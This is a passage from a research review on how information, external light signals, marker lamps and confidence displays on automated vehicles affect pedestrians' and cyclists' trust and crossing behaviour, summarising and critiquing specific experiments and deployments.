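A demonstration can also change people's behaviour by giving them evidence that the car works. In *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020), nine of 19 participants rode in the automated vehicle before the experiment. The distances they wanted between themselves and the approaching vehicle differed significantly from those of the other ten, and the paper suggests that the ride had made them more confident in what the vehicle could do. The comparison is weak because, judging by its statistics, the researchers treated more than a hundred responses from 19 people as independent. Even if the effect is real, a passenger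 learns that the car stops for people but not how it decides to.

### When the information is about performance

People's confidence rises or falls depending on what they learn about the car's abilities. The clearest evidence comes from cyclists, who are also unprotected in a collision but travel faster than pedestrians and usually have to decide while moving.

Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues (2018), in *Cyclists' expectations when encountering automated vehicles*, gave 607 cyclists in 15 countries one of three short descriptions of self-driving cars. All three mentioned sensors covering 360 degrees, software that follows traffic rules, and the unpredictable behaviour of other road users. They differed in how well the cars were supposed to cope:

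- The negative description reported serious accidents, warned that the car might not respond when necessary, and thought it unlikely to cope with unpredictable people.
- The neutral one expected the car to make fewer errors than human drivers and to detect most of its surroundings.
- The positive one claimed that self-driving cars "never make errors or violations" and always respond when necessary.

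Participants then looked at photographs of a car about to turn right across their path and rated, from 1 to 10, how sure they were that it had noticed them. After the negative description, they were slightly less sure about a car marked "self-driving" on its door (4.72) than about an ordinary car (4.88). They were more sure about the self-driving car after the neutral description (5.19 against 4.73) and after the positive one (5.03 against 4.65). Their expectations about whether the car would stop followed the same pattern.

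The three groups read about the same sensors and the same kind of programming, so differences in their knowledge of the mechanism can't explain these results. In Lee and See's terms, the descriptions covered roughly the same process but made different claims about performance. People became more or less confident depending on whether they had read that the machinery worked.

The effects were small. The gap between the self-driving car and the ordinary one differed by about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale between the group that read the negative description and the group that read the neutral one. The differences in what people said they would do were even smaller. Because every group read a description, the experiment can't show whether the neutral and positive descriptions raised people's confidence, the negative one lowered it, or both.

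The positive description made claims that no manufacturer could honestly make, yet it produced no more confidence than the cautiously worded neutral one. Liu and Hirayama propose that carmakers should use television commercials to explain their sensors' range and the meaning of their displays. Manufacturers have an obvious motive to add reassurance to such commercials, but cyclists, at least, seem to respond just as well without it.

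The neutral description did not always have this effect. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. After reading neutral information, its 35 Dutch participants were more confident that an ordinary car had noticed them than that an automated car had. The two results may not conflict, because there were so few participants and the wording differed somewhat. But they suggest that people don't respond predictably to neutral information.

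*Cyclists' intentions to yield for automated cars at intersections* (Vlakveld, van der Kint and Hagenzieker, 2020) used video and a larger sample of 1,009 regular cyclists in the Netherlands. Each cyclist first watched one of three introductions to automated vehicles, lasting about a minute. The positive version said the vehicles were good for road safety. The negative one said they were still far from perfect and that one had already killed a vulnerable road user. The neutral one covered the history of the idea and how long the vehicles would take to become common. According to the researchers, all three were accurate.

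Participants then watched animated clips from a cyclist's point of view, in which a car approached a junction where the cyclist had right of way. The clips ended before the car or the cyclist had slowed down, and participants said what they would do and what they expected the car to do. Some of the automated cars displayed the word "GO" to show that they had detected the cyclist and would give way. The researchers had explained the meaning of this display beforehand. The percentages below are averages across three groups, whose clips ended at different moments.

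| Introductory video | Would slow down for an ordinary car | Would slow down for an automated car | Would slow down for an automated car showing "GO" | Expected the automated car without the sign to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 32% | 48% | 29% | 65% |
| Neutral | 30% | 38% | 23% | 74% |
| Positive | 31% | 38% | 19% | 75% |

Cyclists who had seen the negative video were about 10 percentage points more likely to slow down for an automated car without the sign, and fewer of them expected it to give way. The videos barely changed how cyclists responded to an ordinary car, so the negative one had not just made them more nervous in general. Across all the cars, the positive video did not significantly reduce slowing compared with the neutral one. Many participants may already have believed roughly what it showed, whereas news of a death gave them a reason to change their minds.

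Knowing more about automated vehicles therefore made these cyclists rely on them less. The negative video gave true and relevant information about the vehicles' record but did not explain what makes them brake. The extra caution was not necessarily a mistake, since a collision would harm a cyclist far more than slowing down would.

Participants who had less trust in the capabilities of automated vehicles were more inclined to slow down for them. Trust in technology generally was less strongly associated with slowing down. But Vlakveld and colleagues asked about trust after the clips. By then, participants had said 15 times what they and the cars would do, and they may have given answers about trust that were consistent with those earlier responses.

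### Knowing why a machine makes mistakes

A laboratory task unrelated to traffic offers some evidence that explaining a machine's logic can raise trust. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students search photographs for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Those who learned why it might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more.

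This experiment supports the popular claim better than any of the surveys do, because the researchers changed what people knew about how the machine worked. But the explanation raised people's trust in the aid even when that trust was unwarranted. Knowing why a machine made a mistake can make it seem more sensible without making it more accurate. If pedestrians respond in the same way, those who learn that a driverless car braked because its software mistook a shadow for a person may trust the car more than they should.

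The students were also users of the aid, and they could check its answers without being hurt. A pedestrian can't safely test whether a car will stop by stepping in front of it. She may also reason that software that can mistake a shadow for a person could fail to recognize a real person, in which case the explanation would lower her trust.

An experiment with pedestrians would have to separate knowledge of how the car works from beliefs about how well it performs, which is difficult because any description of the sensors suggests how good they are. One solution would be to tell all participants the same safety record, for example that the car had given way to 998 of the last 1,000 people at a crossing. Half would then learn how the car detects people, predicts their movements and plans its braking. The other half would spend the same time learning something irrelevant to its decisions, such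 as how its battery works. A short factual test would show who had understood the lesson.

Such an experiment would need many more participants than Liu and Hirayama had. If the lesson raised trust by 0.23 standard deviations, as theirs appeared to, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing videos to 600 people is feasible, but bringing that many to a closed road would be expensive. A smaller number might have to make real crossings to test whether a difference in trust also affects when people step out.

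The car should also make some harmless mistakes, such as stopping for a pedestrian who isn't there. If Lee and See are right that trust is fragile when people don't know how the automation works, participants who know the car's logic should lose less trust after a mistake, even if both groups trusted it equally beforehand. The car in Liu and Hirayama's car park stopped correctly all 20 times, so their study could not show how participants respond to a mistake.

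## Does it help if the vehicle shows what it will do and whom it has seen?

In Liu and Hirayama's experiment in a Japanese car park, adding a display increased pedestrians' trust more than explaining the display did. Other experiments have found that people feel safer around a driverless car, and trust it more, when it signals to them. There is less evidence that signals affect when people step into the road, and they seem to add little when a car brakes early and clearly.

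### What a signal can tell a pedestrian

External human–machine interfaces (eHMIs) are lights, displays and sounds meant for people outside a vehicle. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications about them from 2014 to 2025. Lights were the most common design (163 publications), followed by screens and panels (153). Far fewer publications covered sounds (44), images projected onto the road (37) or human-like features such as eyes (47).

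What a signal means matters more to a pedestrian than its form. Most signals carry one or more of these messages:

| Message | What it clears up | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | Whether a person or software is in control | Whether it has detected her and will stop |
| The car has detected a pedestrian | Detection, if she can tell that she is the one | Whether it will stop |
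| The car is about to give way | Intent | Whether it is giving way to her or to someone else |
| It is safe to cross | Intent and, by implication, detection | Whether other vehicles will stop too |

Even if a car displayed all four, a pedestrian could still not know how its software recognised her or why the car braked. External interfaces therefore address intent and detection opacity, but not logic opacity.

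The same light can carry more than one message. In *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, a steady band of light under the windscreen means the car is driving itself. The band starts to pulse 25 m from the pedestrian if the car is going to yield.

Advice to cross is the most contentious message, because a car cannot guarantee what other traffic will do. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2024) tested such advice on a virtual two-lane street. In one version, an automated vehicle stopped in the near lane and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road, regardless of traffic in the far lane. In another, the vehicles were networked and the projected crossing stayed red until both lanes were safe. The 32 participants felt safer with the networked version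 and crossed more cautiously, but the red crossing confused some of them. Most reviews now recommend that a car show what it is doing and leave the decision to the pedestrian.

### A light strip at a zebra crossing and in a car park

Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, followed that principle. They fixed a one-metre strip of LEDs to the top of a Volvo's windscreen. The middle of the strip lit up when the car was in automated mode. The light spread to the edges when the car was about to give way, and shrank back when it was about to drive off. The researchers chose a yellowish white because red, green, blue and amber already have other uses in traffic.

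The real driver sat on the right, and someone else sat behind a dummy steering wheel on the left. When the car was supposedly driving itself, the person at the dummy wheel read a newspaper. Almost all participants believed the car was automated.

In the first experiment, nine people stood beside a road in Gothenburg and imagined they were at a zebra crossing. Eight noticed the strip on the first approach but couldn't work out what it was for. After a short explanation, all nine correctly interpreted the yielding signal, and seven correctly interpreted the automated-mode signal. Three participants said they would start crossing before the car stopped when it gave signals, compared with one when it gave none.

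Two extra people out of nine could easily be chance, and the answers seem inconsistent with how people really cross. The car was travelling at about 12 km/h and participants first looked at it from 50 m away, so it was 15 seconds from reaching them, and almost everyone accepts a gap of more than 6 seconds. The strip's signal that the car would yield also came about 7.5 seconds before the car began to brake, which is far more warning than a car at normal city speed could give.

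The second experiment is more informative. In a parking garage, 24 people walked out from behind a wall to reach a parking meter while the car approached or stood nearby. After nine practice encounters, which included an explanation of the strip, they rated their safety from 1 to 5 in eight more. These are the median ratings:

| | Conventional car | Automated, no signals | Automated, with signals |
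|---|---|---|---|
| Car approaching, then stopping | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Car already stationary | 5 | 4 | 5 |

In both situations, people felt significantly safer with the signals than without them, and about as safe as with the conventional car.

The driver of the conventional car looked for eye contact with the pedestrian, while the person in the driver's seat of the automated car had a newspaper and was plainly not watching the road. The fall from 5 to 3 therefore combines the effect of automation with that of an inattentive person. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues found that a driver looking at his phone made people feel at least as unsafe as an empty seat did. The strip therefore seems able to make up for a person who is ignoring the pedestrian, but the experiment shows less about a car with nobody in it.

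Participants also said the strip showed that the car had noticed them, although it had no signal for detection. One called it "almost like having eye contact with the driver". Their inference was sensible because the light began to spread just as they came round the wall, but it could be wrong on a busy pavement, where the car might be yielding to somebody else.

One person in the first experiment said, "now I can see what the car thinks". The strip showed only the car's mode and what it was about to do. This participant seems to have meant what the car was going to do, as did the American motorcyclist who complained of not knowing what the machine was thinking. If so, a simple light can satisfy some people who say they want to understand the car, even though it reveals nothing about the software.

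### Roadside poles, an avatar and light bands

Bonneviot and colleagues compared three more elaborate designs in an online survey of 731 people. The first used light bands on the car, with arrows and pedestrian symbols in the style of ordinary road signals. The second used an avatar of a chauffeur on the windscreen, who spoke, smiled and raised a hand when the car detected a pedestrian. The third used connected poles every 5 m along the kerb, fitted with traffic lights, loudspeakers and projectors.

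Participants watched short videos of each design and said how they would feel and behave. These are their average answers, from 1 to 6:

| | No interface | Light bands | Avatar | Poles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that the car will stop | 3.36 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Suspicion about whether it will stop | 4.31 | 3.74 | 3.58 | 3.67 |
| Feeling of safety while crossing | 3.27 | 3.83 | 3.99 | 4.02 |
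| Expected hesitation | 4.43 | 3.79 | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Would cross before the car stops | 2.32 | 2.59 | 2.60 | 2.63 |

All three designs raised trust by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, but they had less effect on whether people would cross before the car stopped. On that measure, the average for a conventional car was 2.91, so respondents still expected to be more cautious with an automated car, whichever interface it had.

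The poles' good scores may have little to do with communication, because the poles could also track vehicles and stop them if something went wrong. Someone who relies on a pole to stop a faulty car doesn't need to trust the car very much.

The order of the questions may have inflated all the improvements. Everyone rated the car without an interface first, after reading that the survey was about interfaces meant to make crossing easier, so they could guess how their later ratings were expected to change. Respondents were also only imagining a crossing, and some answers suggest they did not do so very carefully. In a second scenario, where the interfaces warned of danger, willingness to cross still averaged about 3.4 out of 6.

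The avatar scored higher than the light bands for trust and safety when people rated each design separately. But when they ranked the three designs side by side, the avatar tended to come last for both, and people were keener to see the light bands on real cars. The difference between the avatar and the bands is too small for either result to be a good reason to choose one over the other.

The designs grew out of 42 interviews about what pedestrians would need to trust automated vehicles. Bonneviot and colleagues grouped the answers into help with decisions, physical and legal protection, social interaction, and well-being. None of these groups is about explaining how the car decides. Some of the protections interviewees wanted would make it less important to understand the car. One interviewee wanted a device in the street that could stop a car that had failed to spot a pedestrian, and another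 wanted pedestrians to have legal protection from the vehicles.

### One light for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

A driverless car has to signal to everyone around it at once. So in *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) had 40 people each take the roles of pedestrian, driver and cyclist in virtual reality. The cars had a cyan light band on all four sides that pulsed when they were going to yield. Each participant went through 18 short scenes, with and without the light, and with different amounts of other activity on the street.

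The light improved people's ratings by similar amounts in all three roles. The averages below combine the roles:

| | Without the light | With the light |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Understandability (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.93 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 |

Trust and perceived safety each rose by about 0.7 standard deviations, more than in the French survey. The participants were all between 21 and 30, and most were students. Every automated car that displayed the light gave way.

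Behaviour changed less consistently. With the light, drivers entered the junction about 1.3 seconds sooner, but cyclists entered it 1.4 seconds later. The light did not significantly change how long pedestrians waited before stepping out, whereas a cyclist riding across their path delayed them by about 4 seconds.

The pedestrian result may be weak evidence about the light's effect, however. The car that gave way was programmed to yield only after 18 seconds, but when the cyclist was absent, people stepped into the road after 13 to 14 seconds on average. Many of them seem to have left the kerb before the light could have influenced them. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) found that people crossed earlier and more confidently when the vehicle had an interface, which suggests that signals can affect timing.

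Colley and colleagues wanted to know whether the light was intuitive, and write that they did not explain it. But before each scene with the light, participants read that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross, so the experiment tested a light whose meaning they already knew. Habibovic and colleagues' participants were given no such explanation at first, and could not interpret their light. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026), a manuscript, likewise reports that brief instruction speeds up learning.

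The understandability questions, which came from Körber's questionnaire, are partly about predicting what the car will do next. Nothing in the scenes explained the software, so the rise in understandability does not mean that participants learned how the cars decide.

### When braking is signal enough

Sceptics argue that pedestrians already get what they need from a vehicle's motion. According to Tran and colleagues, critics of interfaces say that there is no communication gap to fill, that the many designs create unresolvable dilemmas, and that signals compete for attention and may encourage people to rely on them too much.

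Several results fit the first point. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, changes to the vehicle's exterior made little difference to when people crossed. Habibovic and colleagues' light strip had no significant effect on perceived safety when the car drove past before participants reached the road. Bonneviot and colleagues also cite Schieben and colleagues' conclusion that an interface on the car is useful only where there is no infrastructure such as traffic lights or a marked crossing.

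But slowing down is ambiguous, since a car may slow to turn or because of a queue ahead. In an experiment by Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (2024), an automated vehicle slowed either for the participant or for the traffic in front of it. People can also read too much into gentle braking, as children did in *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle* (2024) when the vehicle gave no other signal.

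When a car begins braking for a pedestrian, the pedestrian needs time to see that it is slowing. After one second of braking from about 40 km/h, the car in the earlier example was less than a metre behind where it would have been without braking. If a light came on with the brakes, the pedestrian could learn perhaps one or two seconds sooner that the car was giving way.

To use those seconds, she has to trust the light. If she sets off after one second and needs 2.9 seconds to cross the lane, she is in the car's path until 3.9 seconds have passed, but a car that wasn't braking would arrive after 3.3. If she waits until she can check the light against the car's motion, she is much safer but hardly needs the light. An early signal therefore saves time only for people who trust it, so it needs to be right. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues,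 2020) is concerned with pedestrians who step out because they follow such a signal uncritically.

Some participants in Colley and colleagues' study complained that the light came too late. The researchers agree that a signal that comes on once the car has stopped only confirms what its braking has already shown, and they recommend giving the signal 3 to 5 seconds before the car would arrive. An earlier signal would be more useful, but also more dangerous if it were wrong.

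A light has a clearer advantage when the car is stationary, because the car then gives no sign of whether it will wait or pull away. A driver's nod used to help in this situation. In Habibovic and colleagues' garage study, the signals raised the median safety rating for a stationary car from 4 to 5. The gain was smaller than for the approaching car, but slow or unclear braking can't explain it.

Much of the dispute arises because people have different situations in mind. A light adds little at a zebra crossing where the car brakes early, but it may be the only sign of what happens next in a car park, or when a car and a pedestrian have both stopped. Tran and colleagues likewise think researchers should ask when, for whom and in what form interfaces are necessary, rather than whether they are necessary in general. They compare the debate to an older one over audible pedestrian signals, which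 even major organisations of blind people in the United States once disagreed about. That debate eventually shifted from whether to have the signals to which junctions needed them.

### Why there is no overall estimate

Nobody seems to have published a meta-analysis of these interfaces' effects. Tran and colleagues considered one but decided it was not feasible. Studies use the same name for different measures, use settings ranging from headsets to public roads, and often leave out effect sizes.

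The three experiments above measured different things, so an average of their results would be precise but would not describe any one of them. Bonneviot and colleagues asked people whether they would trust the car to stop. Colley and colleagues asked whether they trusted and could rely on "the system", which might mean the car, the light or both. Habibovic and colleagues asked people to rate safety and did not measure trust separately.

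Results also depend on the type of study. Tran and colleagues report that virtual reality studies tend to give clear, positive results, while studies with physical prototypes or hidden drivers give more mixed ones. Their review still lists as a point of agreement that interactions are safer and more efficient when vehicles have interfaces. That claim is too strong, because only 10 of the 620 publications focused on places where automated vehicles were already operating, and only 14 on malfunctions, misleading signals or similar problems.

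Tran and colleagues reviewed whether the field is converging, diverging or stalling, and found some of each. Researchers, companies and regulators are converging on simple visual signals that clarify what the car will do, but they still disagree about whether such signals are necessary and how to implement them. Researchers also keep testing new light bars and icons in small laboratory studies, which Tran and colleagues think add little.

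Researchers don't know how much of the benefit comes from showing intent and how much from showing detection. Reviews have found that people often rank intent as most important, but not in every study, and many designs combine the messages. In *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, for example, 21 people took part in three sessions with a real car. As they gained experience, they felt safe to cross closer to a yielding car that displayed its status, what it had perceived and its intention to yield, but any of the three messages could have been responsible.

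An experiment could separate the effect of showing detection from the effect of showing intent by using four versions of the same car: one with no signal, one that shows only that it has detected the participant, one that shows only what it will do, and one that shows both. Some of the cars that had detected the participant would have to drive on. Otherwise, participants would soon learn that detection always meant yielding, and the two signals would tell them the same thing.

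### What cars on the road display

Cars on public roads use far fewer signals than researchers have proposed. Waymo introduced roof-mounted LED domes in 2020, at first to help passengers find their car. By 2023, the domes also showed yellow and green symbols to warn of pedestrians crossing or people getting in or out, and messages telling cyclists that a door was about to open. These are closer to signals that the car has detected someone or that there is a hazard than to a signal that the car will yield.

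Among other companies, Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators. Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai in China rely mainly on the car's motion, and Tran and colleagues found no public record that either had widely deployed a dedicated interface. Mercedes-Benz has received approval for turquoise marker lights, which show that a car is in automated mode but not whether it has detected anyone or will stop. The review covers deployments only up to 2025 and may be missing some in China, where companies have published little.

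Few rules require a signal. Singapore was the only country in the review with a law in force written specifically for automated vehicles. The law covers trials and lets the authorities require distinctive lighting to show that a vehicle is in automated mode. China had published a draft standard for marker lamps in 2023 but had not finalized it. The engineering body SAE International has recommended a design for such lamps since 2019, but manufacturers don't have to follow it.

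Older lighting rules, which were not written for driverless cars, restrict the light signals carmakers can add. Standards in the United States and Canada, both numbered 108, limit the colours, positions, brightness and flashing patterns of exterior lamps. A United Nations regulation allows vehicles to project only white symbols onto the road, which would rule out the green and red zebra crossings that researchers tested in virtual reality.

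So far, regulators have concentrated on turquoise lamps that show whether the automated system is switched on. This message gives pedestrians the least information about their own situation, but it is easy to standardise because it depends only on the system's status. A signal that a car has seen someone or will yield depends on software that can be wrong, and the car's plan can change. A manufacturer might also be held responsible for a collision if a pedestrian relied on such a signal.

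### Does marking a car as automated raise or lower trust?

A marker light shows pedestrians that a car is driving itself. They can then judge it by what they already believe about automated vehicles, instead of treating it like any other driver's car. The light should therefore raise trust among people who think highly of the technology and lower it among those who don't.

In the 15-country survey *Cyclists' expectations when encountering automated vehicles*, a "self-driving" sign made people less sure that the car had noticed them, but only if they had read a negative description of such cars. Dey and colleagues found that presenting a car as automated had no significant effect on average, which could mean that people didn't care or that opposite reactions cancelled out.

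Cyclists in the study by Vlakveld and colleagues reacted more negatively, and knowing that a car was automated made them more cautious. The share who would slow down was 7 to 16 percentage points higher for an automated car without a sign than for an ordinary car, whichever introductory video they had watched. When the automated car clearly signalled its intent by displaying "GO", fewer of them would slow down than for the ordinary car.

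In Habibovic and colleagues' garage study, when the car drove past before the participant reached the road, the only signal lit was the one showing that it was in automated mode. Perceived safety in these encounters did not differ significantly with or without that signal. This is a weak test of a mode light alone, because the encounters posed so little risk that people felt fairly safe anyway.

Marker lights that show a car is in automated mode could well lower trust at first in the United States, where far more people would rather meet a human driver than a driverless car at a crosswalk. They may still be worth having, because someone behind the wheel of an automated car may wave or look straight at a pedestrian without controlling the brakes. A pedestrian who knows that the car is driving itself won't take the wave as a promise to stop.

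The lights could also reduce confusion between companies and levels of automation, but only if regulators strictly limit who may use them. The accidents that Nordhoff and colleagues' American interviewees mentioned mostly involved Tesla's supervised system. If cars that need a human supervisor displayed the same turquoise light as driverless taxis, pedestrians would have even more reason to judge one by the failures of the other.

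## Does it help to show the vehicle's reasons or its uncertainty?

A light on a driverless car can show that the car is about to stop, but not why it is stopping or how certain its judgement is. Showing either would explain more about how the car decides. Researchers have hardly tested whether showing reasons helps people outside the car. The main experiment on showing confidence found that pedestrians responded better when the car displayed it as a percentage than when it braked hesitantly, but the experiment didn't include a car that gave no indication of confidence.

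### What a reason adds

Suppose a driverless car slows as it approaches a woman at an unmarked side street, and it can display one of three messages:

- "I am stopping" shows the car's intent.
- "I am stopping because I detected you" also shows that the car has detected her and that this made it brake, which is a small piece of its decision logic.
- "I am 90% confident" shows how reliable the software rates a judgement to be, but not which judgement. It could be that she is a person, that she wants to cross, or that the car can stop in time.

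Showing the car's reason for slowing is most useful when it might be slowing for something other than the pedestrian. Lee and colleagues tested this situation in virtual reality with 30 participants in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* Cars were queueing at a red light 34 m beyond the participant. Another car approached at 48 km/h and started braking 40 m from the participant, either to give way or to join the queue. It braked at 2.43 m/s² when giving way, stopping 3 m short of the participant, but at only 1.52 m/s² when joining the queue, so it would still have been doing about 27 km/h when it reached the participant's path.

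Participants could partly tell whether the car was giving way or slowing for the queue. Without any light signal, they crossed while the car was between 39 and 6 m away in 21% of approaches when it was giving way, and in 11% when it was slowing for the queue. Flashing headlights raised these shares to 34% and 17%. The headlights flashed in both cases, so they didn't show why the car was slowing. A display reading "stopping for traffic" might have kept some people on the kerb, but the experiment didn't include one.

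Any short reason a vehicle shows leaves a lot out. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 categories. Even for overtaking a cyclist, the experts weighed safety against the law, efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. These reasons would justify a manoeuvre, but they may differ from what made the software choose it.

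### A percentage or a hesitant car

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, tested two ways of showing pedestrians how confident a car is. Their 26 participants, aged 18 to 34 and mostly students or young professionals, wore headsets and walked across a virtual two-lane street at night. The street had no crossing or traffic light, and pedestrians did not have right of way. A car with no visible driver began to brake 35 m away. It showed high or low confidence either on a front display or through its braking:

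| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Display | "Pedestrian Detected" and 90%, with steady braking | "Pedestrian Detected" and 20%, with steady braking |
| Braking | Slows from 11 to 4 m/s, speeds up to 6 m/s, then stops | Slows from 11 to 2 m/s, speeds up to 7 m/s, then stops |

The car stopped in all four versions and then projected a green zebra crossing onto the road. Each participant experienced every version, in varying order. The researchers didn't explain the signals to participants or tell them that the car would always stop.

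Participants felt safer and trusted the car more with the percentage display than with uneven braking, and more when the car's confidence was high than when it was low. The test statistics imply that each difference in perceived safety averaged about 0.9 times its standard deviation across participants, and each difference in trust about 0.7 times.

Interviewees were more divided. Twelve said being told about the car's uncertainty made them feel safer, and ten said it made them feel less safe. One would cross if the car was 90% confident and wait if it was 20% confident, but another said that "even 95% or 85% confidence feels insecure". Twelve said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less. One of those twelve took it as a sign of honesty.

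Many participants didn't know what the number meant. Seven understood it as the car's confidence or certainty and six as how accurately it had detected them, but four thought it was the battery charge. One initially mistook the display for an advertisement. Uneven braking was ambiguous too. Seven people saw it as hesitation about detecting them, while others thought the system had an error or the car was changing its mind.

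### What the comparison leaves out

Luo and colleagues conclude from their results that it is important to show uncertainty clearly. But all four versions of the car showed uncertainty in some form, so the experiment can only compare ways of showing it. A car that braked steadily and projected the green crossing, with no percentage, might have scored higher than any of them.

The display may have done better for reasons other than the percentage. With the display, the car braked steadily, whereas in the other versions it slowed, sped up and slowed again. The words "Pedestrian Detected" also appeared only with the percentages. One participant said these words increased trust but a figure like 20% raised doubts about the car's actions.

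On average, participants thought the car seemed more confident when it displayed 20% than when it braked unevenly. They may have relied more on how the car moved than on the number. Luo and colleagues also suggest that the steadier braking may explain the result.

The car stopped every time, whatever percentage it displayed, so people's higher trust at 90% was not better calibrated. A percentage can help people calibrate their trust only if cars displaying a high figure stop more reliably than cars displaying a low one. The study also reports no data on when people stepped out, so it is unclear whether those who said they would wait at 20% actually waited.

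A car can even drive more safely when its confidence is low. In this experiment, the number showed the car's confidence about the pedestrian and her intention to cross. The researchers had the car stop even when confidence was low because that was the cautious choice. A pedestrian who sees "20%" cannot tell that the software stops the car when confidence is low.

If the number were the chance that the car will stop, 90% would be far too low. About once every five days, a pedestrian who relied on it twice a day would step in front of a car that didn't stop. A reassuring figure would have to be well above 99.9%, and few pedestrians could use the difference between 99.99% and 99.9999%.

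Instead of displaying its confidence, the car could show "stopping for you" only when the software's confidence is high enough. Pedestrians would have no number to interpret, but they would have to learn to wait when no message appears. Luo and colleagues mention a related design in which the colour of a projected crossing depends on the car's confidence.

### Comparisons with no uncertainty display

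Studies of people inside cars have made the comparison missing here. In *Can you rely on me?* (Peintner, Manger and Riener, 2022), 49 people used a driving simulator in which the car could not predict with certainty what a pedestrian would do. It displayed its intended decision with a confidence value, and participants could help it. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) reports that showing uncertainty as either bars or percentages lowered trust compared with not showing it.

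This result is a reason not to assume that showing a percentage would make pedestrians trust a car more. It isn't conclusive, though, because participants in the simulator may have taken the number as a request for help, which a pedestrian would have no reason to do. Other studies that Jansen and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, bars showing the system's reliability lowered trust, while in another, human-like symbols that signalled the system's limits raised it.

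Research on delivery robots provides some evidence about people outside a vehicle, though a robot on the pavement is much less dangerous than a car. Luo and colleagues cite online research by Cumbal and colleagues in which showing a robot's confidence made it more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, tried something similar with passers-by on a university campus in Sydney. The researchers remotely controlled a small robot, which stopped in front of a puddle with leaves in it. A pair of lenses flipped open on its shell, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture with the puddle highlighted, along with a description of the problem and a request for help.

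Of the passers-by interviewed after engaging with the robot, ten said they trusted it more, six said their trust had not really changed and one trusted it less. But these people had chosen to stop. Based on average foot traffic, roughly 13,000 people passed during the study's 15.5 hours, and Yu and colleagues recorded a person or group helping only 29 times. Most people walked past without noticing the robot.

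Some of the added trust may also have come from a mistake. Five participants believed that the robot was looking for information as part of its training, and one expected it to solve the same problem by itself next time, but a researcher was steering it with a gamepad. Seeing what a machine is unsure about can therefore lead people to invent an explanation of how it works. Yu and colleagues also point out that the robot's uncertainty mattered little to bystanders because they weren't waiting for its delivery. A car that is unsure about a pedestrian, however, could injure her.

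### Few reasons for people on the pavement

No published experiment appears to have measured how giving pedestrians a reason for a car's action affects their trust. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review, covers explanations for people outside the car, but the displays it describes mostly show the car's behaviour and status. In this sense, a lamp that means "stopping" is an explanation, although it gives no reason for the stop.

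Researchers have begun to use language models to design how automated vehicles communicate with people outside them. In *Automating eHMI Action Design with LLMs for Automated Vehicle Communication* (2025), a model turned messages into actions for a car's external interface, and people rated the results. In one scenario, parking restrictions prevent a driverless taxi from picking up a passenger, but the taxi tells the person only that it can't stop there and asks them to walk to another spot. *See2Refine* (2026) improves such designs with feedback from a model that also processes images. This work is about how to convey a message, not whether giving a reason makes people trust the car.

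People seem to come up with their own reasons when a car gives none. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), a virtual-reality study, some pedestrians thought a car that was stopping to give way had malfunctioned, which made them distrustful and tense. They trusted the cars more when the cars projected their intended paths onto the ground, even though the projections didn't explain why a car had chosen its path.

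### What passengers make of reasons

Most experiments on giving reasons involve people inside the car. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) reports that Koo and colleagues found drivers felt most positive when a car gave only the reason for an action, such as "Obstacle ahead", without describing the action. But the same paper notes that explanations have not always increased trust. In one study, an explanation given after the car had asked the driver to take over made people feel they understood more but did not increase their trust. Jansen and colleagues describe another study in which reasons helped people predict what the car would do but did not directly raise trust. Liu and Hirayama's lesson about a car's display had much the same effect on pedestrians.

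Reasons can also reveal a car's mistakes. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, gave 39 people three simulated rides of about four minutes each, with spoken explanations. On one ride, the explanations were vague, so that a cyclist was a "vehicle" and a red light a "traffic sign". On the other two, they were specific and exposed any error in what the car had recognised, for example when it took a pedestrian for a cyclist. The errors never affected the driving, and the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride. These are the average ratings out of 7:

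| Explanations | Wrong explanations | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Hidden by the wording | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, few errors | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, many errors | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

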